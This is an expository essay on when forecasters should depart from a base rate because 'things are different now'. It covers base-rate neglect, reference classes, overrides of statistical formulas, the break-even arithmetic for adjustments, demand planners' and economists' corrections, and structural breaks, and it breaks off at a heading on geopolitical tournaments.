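# When adjusting away from a base rate because "things are different now" helps or hurts

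## Base rates, adjustments and the arithmetic of when an adjustment helps

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 12 of the last 100 students on a course dropped out, the base rate of dropping out is 12% and those 100 students are the reference class. Forecasters are usually advised to start with the base rate and then adjust it for whatever sets the present case apart. The claim that things are different now, so the old record no longer applies, causes more trouble than most reasons for adjusting. Sometimes it is right, because a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes, which statisticians call a structural break, has made older data misleading. At other times nothing important has changed, or something has and the forecaster overreacts to it. People now make the claim about artificial intelligence to support both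 higher and lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. But the claim is much older, and several fields have enough forecasts and outcomes to check how well forecasters have done by relying on it.

In the 1970s, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Most guessed around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had agreed with everyone else's, recalled that about 40% of such teams never finished and that the rest took seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, and nobody taught from it.

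The two-year guess came from the inside view, which means forecasting a case from its own details and causes, such as the chapters planned and the pace so far. Fox's figures supplied the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Kahneman calls the prediction one would make knowing only a case's category the "baseline prediction", and he treats it as the anchor for later adjustments. More generally, a baseline forecast is the forecast before any case-specific adjustment, and the adjustment is the difference between the forecast someone makes and that baseline. Fox's remark that the team was a little below average justified a small adjustment for the worse, but the wish to believe in two years was no reason to adjust at all. Kahneman adds that the close match between Fox's range and the eventual eight years was surely a fluke, which is fair, since the evidence is one project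 and Fox's memory of some others.

### Base-rate neglect

Fox knew the record of other teams but didn't use it until someone asked. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, produced a similar lapse in an experiment. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a conservative, careful 45-year-old who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

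The design works without anyone knowing how much Jack's puzzles reveal about his profession. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a man is an engineer as the prior odds (30/70 in one group, 70/30 in the other) multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often engineers fit the description than lawyers do. Both groups read the same description, so the likelihood ratio cancels out of the comparison. The second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times the first group's. If the first group is right to give a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

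The result was starker with another description, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote to carry no information about the man's profession. Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. The median answer in both groups was 50%. When the same people judged a man about whom they knew nothing, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They understood the base rate but ignored it when given worthless detail.

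Psychologists have since argued about how general this base-rate neglect is. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, returned to the engineer-lawyer problem to ask whether people neglect base rates as a rule or whether it depends on how they mentally represent the problem. The base rate matters in the way Bayes' rule requires only if subjects take seriously that the descriptions were drawn at random. Doubt about whether they did is a reasonable objection to the experiment, but it applies less to a forecaster who deliberately picks a reference class and then disregards it because of a vivid detail.

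### Three baselines under one name

A forecaster who follows the advice to "start from the outside view" can adjust from at least three different baselines. The first is a past frequency or, for a quantity, a past average. The second is no change, the forecast that next year will look like this year. The third is trend extrapolation, the forecast that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (someone selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), describes the base rate as a zeroth derivative and a linear trend as a first derivative, which is a loose but useful comparison.

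Whether an adjustment helped can depend on the baseline it is measured from. Suppose some quantity averaged 80 over the past decade, stood at 100 last year and stands at 110 now. For next year, the past average gives 80, no change gives 110, and the trend gives 120. Someone who forecasts 115 has adjusted up by 35 from the average, up by 5 from no change, or down by 5 from the trend. If the result is 111, the forecast misses by 4, while the average misses by 31, the trend by 9 and no change by 1. The adjustment therefore helped relative to the average and the trend, but hurt relative to no change.

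*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gave the standard definitions of the outside view and the inside view. The outside view relies on statistics from cases similar to the present one in relevant ways. Plans, obstacles and scenarios belong to the inside view, and so does the extrapolation of current trends. Many people who now use the term "outside view" would count trend extrapolation as part of it.

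In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he had heard people call the "outside view" and the "inside view", mostly in conversations about when AI would arrive. The outside-view list included reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to the crowd, suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction, and intuitions presented as "priors". Trend extrapolation was also on the inside-view list, for cases where the speaker had an argument for choosing that trend. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. Kokotajlo objected that reference classes have earned a good reputation, which people then extend to the other items. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he recommended dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

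Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far in advising people to stop using the term "outside view". One reviewer replied that the distinction between outside and inside views had often improved the reviewer's own judgments, and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. Another saw a real difference between his two lists, since people use outside-view methods to look for regularities and inside-view methods to look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo found it sensible to ask only that people say what they mean by the term, but he stood by his stronger advice. The milder advice is probably enough for general conversation. His point is harder to dismiss when judging adjustments, because nobody can measure a departure from a baseline that the forecaster has not specified.

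### The reference class problem

A forecaster who relies on a past frequency still has to choose which class of past cases to count. In his nineteenth-century treatise *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn, the logician known for Venn diagrams, observed that every individual thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He noted that a more specific class resembles the case better but has fewer members, so a forecaster who keeps narrowing the class eventually runs out of statistics.

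A large class of loosely matched past cases can give a better estimate than a small class of close matches. Suppose the true chance in the case at hand is 5%. If twenty closely matched cases share that underlying rate, their observed frequency will typically miss it by about 4.9 percentage points, and more than a third of the time the twenty will include no event. A looser class of 1,000 cases with an underlying rate of 8% will typically miss by 3.1 points, almost entirely because its underlying rate differs from 5%. The looser class would give the worse estimate if its underlying rate were 12%.

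The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed taking the base rate from the narrowest class that still gives stable frequencies. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, object that stability comes in degrees, so the rule doesn't determine where to stop narrowing. They illustrate this with Meehl's chance of dying within the year. He was a 75-year-old white man, a class for which actuaries had ample data. A damaged heart valve raised the figure, a daily five-mile walk lowered it, and an enlarged left ventricle raised it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own class. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 classes, most of them nearly empty.

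Political questions run out of comparable cases sooner. *Multitudinous outside views* considers how long Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men had a life expectancy of 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better reference class, and dictators of small countries better still. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who watched Gaddafi die after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. The essay concludes that a reference class always rests on some model of how the world works, and suggests consulting several models. This is sensible, though readers pointed out that the essay gives no rule for weighting them.

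In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting platform Metaculus, Beck cautions that a frequency is only a starting point when the event being forecast is not a random draw. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% would be a decent starting estimate for next year, but whether a test happens depends on politics rather than chance.

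Beck's main example of a justified departure is inflation after the outbreak of COVID-19. By his count, annual American inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the previous 30, so a forecaster early in the pandemic could have defended any base rate from zero to about 20%. Inflation then surged. Beck's test is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and the pandemic clearly met it, though he admits that he stayed too close to the base rate himself. The test is much easier to apply afterwards, and a single case chosen because a departure would have improved the forecast cannot show how often departures do so. The example does show that there is no sharp line between choosing a reference class and adjusting a forecast. One forecaster might start from all 73 years and adjust upward because of the pandemic, while another counts only years with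 a comparable shock. They may arrive at the same number, but the second forecaster's list of cases can be checked by someone else.

### Broken legs

The classic argument for overriding a statistic comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared the predictions of clinicians with those of simple formulas. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, a sociologist's equation for predicting who goes to the cinema gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilized in a hip cast. It would be foolish to stick to 0.84, because the equation leaves out broken legs, which are rare but decisive in this case.

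The example is so persuasive because anyone can verify the cast, with almost no chance of error, and anyone can see how a cast affects a trip to the cinema. Most alleged special circumstances are neither easy to verify nor clear in their effect. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has changed may be wrong about that, and may also be wrong about how such a change affects reoffending.

Grove and Meehl compiled 136 studies that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule, on questions ranging from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. The rule did clearly better in 64 studies, the two did about equally well in another 64, and the humans did clearly better in 8. In most of the studies the humans had all the information the rule used and more, so they could look for "broken legs", the exceptional facts that a rule leaves out. Grove and Meehl conclude that when clinicians override the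 formula, they tend to be wrong. The clinician and the formula score the same when they agree, so any difference between them comes from the overrides. If the overrides were right more often than wrong, clinicians would do better than the formula overall, and they don't.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for the half of the studies in which clinicians and formulas did about equally well. There, the same reasoning implies only that overrides were right about as often as wrong. Grove and Meehl also acknowledge a gap in the reasoning, which is that many disagreements with a formula have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Genuine broken-leg overrides could be improving predictions while these other errors outweigh the gains. In 1996 they knew of no study that separated the two effects, and they advised overriding only in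 clear-cut cases and setting a high threshold.

Later research on American bail decisions addresses the question more directly because it isolates the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the rest to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This fits the broken-leg story well, since some people can identify real exceptions but most see far too many.

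Reviews from other fields are slightly more favorable to human judgment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, notes that people with extra information often misjudge when to override the algorithm, trusting it both too much and too little. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory work in which people used additional numbers poorly, especially when the relationship was nonlinear, but handled verbal information fairly well, using what was correct and quickly spotting what was not.

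A case's uniqueness is not by itself a reason to adjust. Grove and Meehl remark that every epidemic is unique, yet the principles of epidemiology still hold. They ask the reader to imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one live round and the other holding five. Although the prisoner will play only once, nobody would say the choice doesn't matter.

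### The break-even rule

How good does an adjustment have to be before it beats leaving the baseline alone? Let the baseline be b, the true value b + d, and the adjustment a, so that the forecast is b + a. The baseline misses by d and has squared error d². The adjusted forecast misses by d − a and has squared error (d − a)². The improvement is

d² − (d − a)² = 2ad − a² = a²(2d/a − 1),

which is positive only if d/a exceeds 1/2. The needed change must lie in the same direction as the change made and be more than half its size. Raise a forecast by 10 when the truth called for 6, and the miss shrinks from 6 to 4. Raise it by 10 when the truth called for 4, and the miss grows from 4 to 6. Getting the direction right is therefore not enough.

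Over many cases the average improvement is 2E[ad] − E[a²], where E stands for the average over the cases. Adjustments as a body reduce squared error if E[ad]/E[a²] exceeds 1/2. This ratio is the scale factor, and it has a second meaning. Suppose someone had multiplied every adjustment by the same number k. The mean squared error would have been

E[(d − ka)²] = E[d²] − 2kE[ad] + k²E[a²],

which is smallest at k = E[ad]/E[a²]. The scale factor is the number by which the adjustments should have been multiplied to give the smallest squared error.

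Four invented forecasts show what it can reveal:

| Adjustment made (a) | Change needed (d) | Squared error of baseline | Squared error after adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | +8 | 64 | 4 |
| +10 | −2 | 4 | 144 |
| −5 | −4 | 16 | 1 |
| +20 | +9 | 81 | 121 |
| **Total** | | **165** | **270** |

The forecaster got the direction right three times out of four, but the adjustments were so large that they made the forecasts worse than the baseline. The products ad sum to 260 and the squares a² to 625, so the scale factor is about 0.42. Had the forecaster made every adjustment 0.42 times as large, the total error would have fallen to about 57, roughly a third of the baseline's.

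| Scale factor | What it means for the adjustments |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | They went the wrong way on balance; even smaller versions would have hurt |
| 0 to 1/2 | They went the right way on balance but so far that the plain baseline did better |
| 1/2 to 1 | They helped, and smaller ones would have helped more |
| Above 1 | They helped, and larger ones would have helped more |

We would expect factors below 1 from people who ignore how weak their evidence is. Kahneman and Tversky set out the statistical rule that the less accurate a prediction is likely to be, the closer it should stay to the base rate. To test whether people follow it, they handed out short sketches of schoolboys, now supposedly graduate students, and asked which fields of study were most likely. They told one group that such sketches lead to a correct answer about 55% of the time, and the other about 27%. The second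 group recognized that its evidence was weaker, reporting 56% confidence on average against 70%, but its rankings of the fields were not meaningfully closer to the base rates.

Grove and Meehl's argument about overrides is a special case of the same rule. When both prediction and outcome are yes or no, every override changes the prediction by one unit. The needed change is one unit if the override is right and zero if it is wrong. The scale factor is therefore the share of overrides that are right, and the break-even point of 1/2 is equivalent to their requirement that clinicians be right more often than not.

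A single factor for a whole set of forecasts can mislead because the adjustments are squared, which lets a few large ones dominate. A forecaster who made many sound small adjustments and two large, bad ones may look hopeless. Where there are enough cases, the factor is worth computing separately for large and small adjustments, or for upward and downward ones.

### Probabilities and the choice of score

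The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Some studies sum the squared gap over all possible answers, so their scores run from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, this doubles every score but does not affect comparisons between forecasts. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects chance in the outcome and does not depend on the forecast. The first is the squared error from before, so the halfway rule still applies.

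Suppose a forecaster moves from a base rate of 5% to 20% because things are different now. If the event happens, the Brier score improves by 0.2625, from 0.9025 to 0.64. If it does not, the score worsens by 0.0375, from 0.0025 to 0.04. The possible gain is seven times the possible loss, so the adjustment improves the expected score only if the true odds of the event are better than one to seven, a chance of more than 12.5%. That threshold is the midpoint between the two forecasts and two and a half times the base rate.

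A single outcome can't show whether an adjustment was wise. If the event happens, every upward adjustment looks good, including a reckless one. Over many questions the luck averages out, so we can estimate the scale factor without knowing the true chances, by replacing d with the outcome minus the baseline.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. For rare events, the same adjustment can improve the expected score under one rule and worsen it under the other. If a forecaster moves from 1% to 10% and the event happens, the logarithmic score improves by ln(0.10/0.01), about 2.30. If the event does not happen, the score worsens by ln(0.99/0.90), about 0.095. The expected gain and loss balance when the true chance is 0.095/(2.30 + 0.095), or about 4.0%. Under the Brier score, the break-even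 point is 5.5%.

| Choice between | Break-even chance, Brier score | Break-even chance, logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 20% | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 2.2% |

The gap widens toward zero because the logarithmic score depends on ratios. If an event happens, having said 0.1% instead of 1% adds the same logarithmic penalty as having said 1% instead of 10%, but it barely changes the Brier score. The same break-even points apply to downward moves. Cutting an estimate from 10% to 0.1% improves the expected logarithmic score only if the true chance is below 2.2%, while it improves the expected Brier score whenever the true chance is below 5.05%.

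A forecast of exactly 0% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens. This is one argument for Beck's advice that a base rate of 0% is rarely sensible, even after 30 years without an event. The rule of succession, which he mentions, adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record, so zero in 30 becomes one in 32, or about 3%.

If the true chance of a disaster is 5%, a forecast of 1% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 10%, but a worse expected logarithmic score. Neither score is correct in general. The choice between them depends on how bad it is to call an unlikely event nearly impossible, and people who disagree about that can disagree about an adjustment even if they agree on every fact.

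## Corrections to statistical forecasts by company planners and economists

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, then let staff change the forecast. If a company keeps the software's forecast, the staff's forecast and the eventual sales, anyone can check whether the change helped. Such records isolate the effect of the overrides, which the studies that Grove and Meehl compiled could not do. The baseline is the software's forecast, usually an extrapolation of past sales. Staff usually justify changing it by saying that something is about to happen that the sales history doesn't reflect, such as a promotion.

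### Demand planners in four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. It grew out of a more detailed working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). The three manufacturers forecast a month ahead and the retailer a week ahead. At the start of each period, software produced the initial forecasts. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review promotional plans, weather forecasts and news of customers, and agreed on final figures. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, the other two manufacturers a little over 60%, and the retailer about 10%.

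The errors below are percentages of actual sales, ignoring sign.

| Adjustments | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
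| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Cutting the forecast helped in both groups. Raising it reduced the manufacturers' median error, but a minority of increases were so excessive that the mean error rose by ten points. The median increase was 20% of the software's forecast and the mean was 57%, so a few increases must have been very large.

Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between cuts and increases. If the forecast is 100 and sales are 50, the error is 100%, but if sales are 200, it is only 50%. Percentage errors therefore penalize forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, which makes increases look worse. But the contrast also appears in the share of adjustments that went the wrong way or too far, which doesn't depend on the error measure. At the manufacturers, 34% of the increases went the wrong way (sales came in below the software's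 original forecast), against 28% of the cuts. Another 32% of the increases went the right way but too far, against 25% of the cuts.

The retailer's increases are poor evidence about judgment, even though half of them went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, explain that the retailer's planners were often estimating the level that demand had only a small chance of exceeding, because they wanted to know how much stock to hold. Raising 500 units to 550 may be a sensible stocking decision even if 500 is the better forecast of sales. But the planners still called the results "forecasts" and had never decided what chance of running out they were willing to accept.

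How much the retailer's cuts appear to help depends on the baseline. They reduced the software's mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest sales figure, would have had a mean error of 24.5% on the same cases. The software was badly tuned, and the planners' cuts corrected only part of the resulting error.

### Why size and direction matter

Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments into larger and smaller ones at the median size for each organisation and direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, against 55% of the smaller ones. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners need some courage to make a large change. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain it to senior managers if it goes wrong, and so tends to have solid information about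 an event that isn't in the software's data. Small changes often come from hedging on a weak rumour, or from wanting to have some influence on the forecast. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the early items on the agenda than the late ones, which is hard to explain by differences in the quality of the information.

People are also very good at finding reasons for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day of Saddam Hussein's capture in 2003, Bloomberg News explained a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds by the capture, and half an hour later explained a fall the same way. A planner who can explain every small movement in a sales graph will find many reasons to think that next month is special.

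The researchers attribute the difference between increases and cuts to optimism, which planners pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing when they estimate what a promotion will do. Another possible explanation is that the planners were right about the promotion but expected its effect a month too soon. If so, they should rarely adjust in the wrong direction twice in a row. But at the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments made immediately after a wrong-way adjustment also went the wrong way, about the same as the overall rate.

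Adjustments helped most when they went in the same direction as the latest change in sales. The median error dropped by 6 percentage points when planners raised the forecast after sales had risen, and by 12 points when they cut it after sales had fallen. Adjustments in the opposite direction to the latest change made little difference. Fildes and colleagues conjecture that in the helpful cases, the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. If so, those planners had early sales data to support their reason for expecting a change, which planners predicting a reversal lacked.

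Forbidding small adjustments did not improve accuracy when Fildes and colleagues tested the idea on data they had held back from the rest of their analysis. Undoing the smaller half of the manufacturers' increases raised the mean error slightly, from 42.5% to 45.1%, because the most damaging mistakes were among the large increases. Undoing the smaller half of the cuts raised the mean error from 29.8% to 36.0%. Small adjustments may waste time, but they weren't what made the forecasts inaccurate. Halving every increase worked better, reducing the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% and the median from 21.7% to 18.1%. Halving the cuts removed most of their benefit, because the planners had been roughly right about how far to cut.

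Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' overall gain from adjusting was 3.6 percentage points and say that banning upward adjustments would have raised it to over 20. The larger figure is the average gain on downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, as the 3.6 is, the gain would be about 9 points. That is still a large improvement, though no company could forecast sensibly if its planners were never allowed to raise a forecast.

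### Later studies of planners

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments usually improved it, especially when they were large. More seriously, the study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. This weakens the favourable interpretation of the earlier results, that planners make large adjustments when they have important new information.

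Better software hasn't removed the pattern. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl examined 30 million daily forecasts that an AI system made for individual products in a large European grocer's stores. Planners changed roughly 5% of them, and according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a university summary of the 2022 paper, half of the changes helped. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while cuts were rarer and more accurate. One reason was that planners adjusted for weather or discounts the system had already taken into account. When they knew about something outside the system's data, such as a local event or a competitor's move, their chance of improving the forecast could rise above 70%.

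Even when a special circumstance is real and important, adjusting for it makes the forecast worse if the baseline already includes it. Forecasters can easily forget to check this.

Studies differ on whether human adjustments help more when the future is uncertain. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment in retail and found that adjustments helped most at long horizons with low uncertainty, and were least likely to help at short horizons with high uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from another large retailer, reports that managers improved on a model when past data were limited or the environment was uncertain, and harmed the forecast when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. "Uncertainty" may mean different things in the two papers.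 When sales of a familiar product vary randomly, a manager has no extra information to add, but when the product is new or the market has changed, the software has little relevant data and a manager's knowledge may be worth more. This fits Fildes and colleagues' original finding that adjustments did better on products with steadier sales.

### Economists and their models

Economists who forecast with large statistical models routinely adjust the models' forecasts, and in 1990 Stephen McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, measured how the adjustments affected accuracy. Earlier studies had compared adjusted forecasts from one model with unadjusted forecasts from another, so nobody could tell whether the adjustments or the models made the difference. Four prominent forecasters of the US economy gave McNees their forecasts from before and after adjustment, covering about three years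 and 21 variables.

Adjustment improved 62% of the 841 forecasts made one quarter ahead, including 90% of those for short-term interest rates but only 36% of those for imports. The models ran on quarterly data, but forecasters could look up interest rates during the quarter, so they had information that their models lacked. They had no reliable current figures for imports. At eight quarters ahead, where knowing the current interest rate helps much less, adjustment improved 60% of interest rate forecasts. For growth in total output, which the public probably cared about most, adjustment helped 55% of the time at one quarter ahead and 50% after that.

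McNees also examined whether the adjustments were the right size. About 26% were in the wrong direction. Another 11% were in the right direction but more than twice as large as needed, which by the break-even rule made the forecast worse. A further 17% overshot by less and still improved the forecast, and the remaining 46% were too small. McNees concluded that a smaller adjustment would have been better in the first three groups, which made up 54% of the total, and that forecasters were generally too aggressive.

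The 54% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outcomes fall on both sides of a well-centred forecast, so even perfectly judged adjustments would turn out too large about half the time. Most of the adjustments that went the right way were also too small. McNees's estimates of the ideal weight on the adjustments, which is the same as the scale factor, are better evidence. He calculated this weight for each of 71 combinations of forecaster and variable. It was distinguishably below 1 in 32 of them and above 1 in 13, although he used a very loose statistical threshold and had only about a dozen forecasts for each. The forecaster whose adjustments helped most often, 68% of the time, also made them too large most often.

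These economists did better than the demand planners. Their adjustments generally made the models' forecasts more accurate, and somewhat smaller adjustments would have helped more. McNees thought they obviously had to adjust, because droughts, oil shocks and credit controls keep hitting the economy and a model of its normal behaviour can't allow for them all.

### When the average shifts

In October 1941, the economists Shoup, Friedman and Mack wrote that "the times are so different now" and warned that relations which held in 1935–39 might have vanished. Castle, Clements and Hendry quote them in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016), a survey of how such changes affect forecasts. Clements and Hendry had studied such changes since the 1990s, and their main conclusion is that most kinds do surprisingly little lasting harm to forecasts, with the exception of a shift in the average.

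Take a simple model in which the quantity to be forecast, y, depends on one other variable, x:

y = m + b(x − c) + e

Here m is the long-run average of y, c is the long-run average of x, b is the strength of the connection and e is random noise. If m rises by s and the forecaster doesn't notice, forecasts will be too low by s on average until the forecaster revises m. If b changes instead, the extra error is the change in b multiplied by (x − c), which is positive in some periods and negative in others and averages out to zero. The forecasts become less accurate, but they aren't consistently too high or too low. Leaving out a relevant variable does similarly limited damage as long as that variable's average doesn't change.

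Hendry (2003), in *Forecasting Pitfalls*, illustrates this with a car journey. If the driver's map shows some roads that don't exist, and this typically adds 10% to her journeys, she can add 10% to every estimate and be right on average. But if a bridge closes, she will be late by the same large amount every day as long as she trusts the map. A driver who ignores maps and predicts that today's journey will take as long as yesterday's will be wrong on the day the bridge closes, but will do well from then on.

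Economists build many economic models to return to a long-run average. When that average shifts, the models keep forecasting a return to the old one, so their forecasts miss in the same direction quarter after quarter.

One remedy is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model forecast 2% growth and the result was −1%, the error was −3 percentage points, so a next forecast of 2.5% becomes −0.5%. Economists often do this by hand to bring a model back in line with the latest data.

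The latest error contains noise as well as any shift, so correcting for it brings that noise into the next forecast. Let the noise have variance v and be uncorrelated from one period to the next. Without a correction, the forecast made after a shift of size s has an expected squared error of s² + v. With the correction, the shift cancels, but the last period's noise is added to this period's, so the expected squared error is 2v whether or not anything has shifted. The correction therefore reduces the expected squared error only if s² is greater than v, which means the shift must be larger than the noise's standard deviation. The scale factor that minimizes the expected squared error is s²/(s² + v), which exceeds 1/2 under the same condition.

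With the noise variance set at 1, the expected squared errors are:

| Policy | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the model alone | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Add half the latest error | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Add the whole latest error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened doubles the squared error. Castle, Clements and Hendry compare the correction to insurance. If a shift is in force in only one period out of ten, always correcting in full reduces the average squared error only if the shifts are more than about three times the typical noise. Adding only half the forecast error to the next forecast increases the squared error by a quarter as much when nothing has changed, and still removes most of the extra squared error caused by a shift of twice the typical noise.

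Around the financial crisis, corrections improved forecasts of British GDP growth but worsened forecasts of British unemployment. For annual GDP growth from 2008 to mid-2011, an intercept correction cut the typical error (root mean squared error) of a simple model based on past growth from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. For the unemployment rate from 2009 to 2014, a correction to a standard model raised the typical error from 0.90 to 1.10. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, although output had fallen by 6% and most people would have expected unemployment to leave its old path too. A model that also took account of interest rates, inflation and growth forecast it adequately without a correction. The unemployment result rests on six annual forecasts. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80, methods that adapt quickly beat the standard models.

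A forecaster in 2009 could have argued convincingly that both series had broken, and would have been right about only one. Intercept correction at least has the advantage of adjusting a forecast only after an error has appeared. It can't predict a break, and the first observation afterwards is hard to use because a real shift, which the forecaster should act on, looks the same as a data error, which the forecaster should ignore.

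### How much of the past to use

Another way to respond to a suspected break is to throw away the data from before it. Forecasters at one of the four companies told Fildes and Goodwin that they never used demand data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested this. Sometimes the companies fitted their methods to only the last six months, which leaves very little data for telling a pattern from noise.

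Suppose a quantity varies from year to year around some average with a standard deviation of 2, and there are 40 years of records. A forecaster suspects that the average changed five years ago. The long record gives a steady estimate, but 35 of its 40 years may be out of date, so it misses seven-eighths of any shift. The last five years are free of that problem but give a noisier estimate. The expected squared errors in estimating the present average are:

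| True shift five years ago | Using all 40 years | Using the last 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 6.99 | 0.80 |

The short record becomes the better choice once the shift exceeds about 0.96, which is less than half of the ordinary variation from year to year. But the forecaster doesn't know the true shift. She sees only the difference between the recent average and the older one, and even with no shift, chance would make that difference larger than 0.96 about a third of the time. So with five years of figures, she can't reliably detect a shift just large enough to justify dropping the old data. She needs other evidence, such as a change in the law or in the method of measurement.

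Sometimes the shift is obvious. Hendry notes that British prices rose about sevenfold in the century from 1870 to 1970 and then sevenfold again in the next twenty years. Anyone who forecast inflation in 1980 from the whole record would have been badly wrong. But people can also make adjustments they should not make because they rely on an old precedent. Hendry imagines a forecaster in 1947 who remembers the slump after the First World War, sees another huge deficit and another army coming home, and forecasts mass unemployment. Someone who just repeated the previous year's rate would have made many small errors, but Hendry thinks they would never have added up to an error as large as the 1947 forecaster's.

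The recent record was a worse guide than the longer one to the American inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. Beck counted 15 years with inflation above 5% in the previous 73, all of them in the first 43. Under the rule of succession, the chance of inflation above 5% in the next year was about 21% based on all 73 years and about 3% based on the last 30. Forecasters who used only the last 30 years were relying on an earlier claim that things were different now, because they assumed that inflation had changed for good around the start of that period.

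That earlier claim was reasonable. Over 30 calm years and one year of surging inflation, someone who said 3% every year would have better total Brier and logarithmic scores than someone who said 21% every year. The mistake was to stay at 3% after the pandemic had upset the conditions that kept inflation low. Beck suggests that the same attachment to the base rate may have led the Federal Reserve to underestimate the surge. He himself failed to foresee how high inflation would go, and then how long it would last. The first error was hard to avoid without a good theory of what the pandemic would do to prices. An intercept correction can reduce errors like the second, because by then the forecasts had already begun to miss in the same direction.

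## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

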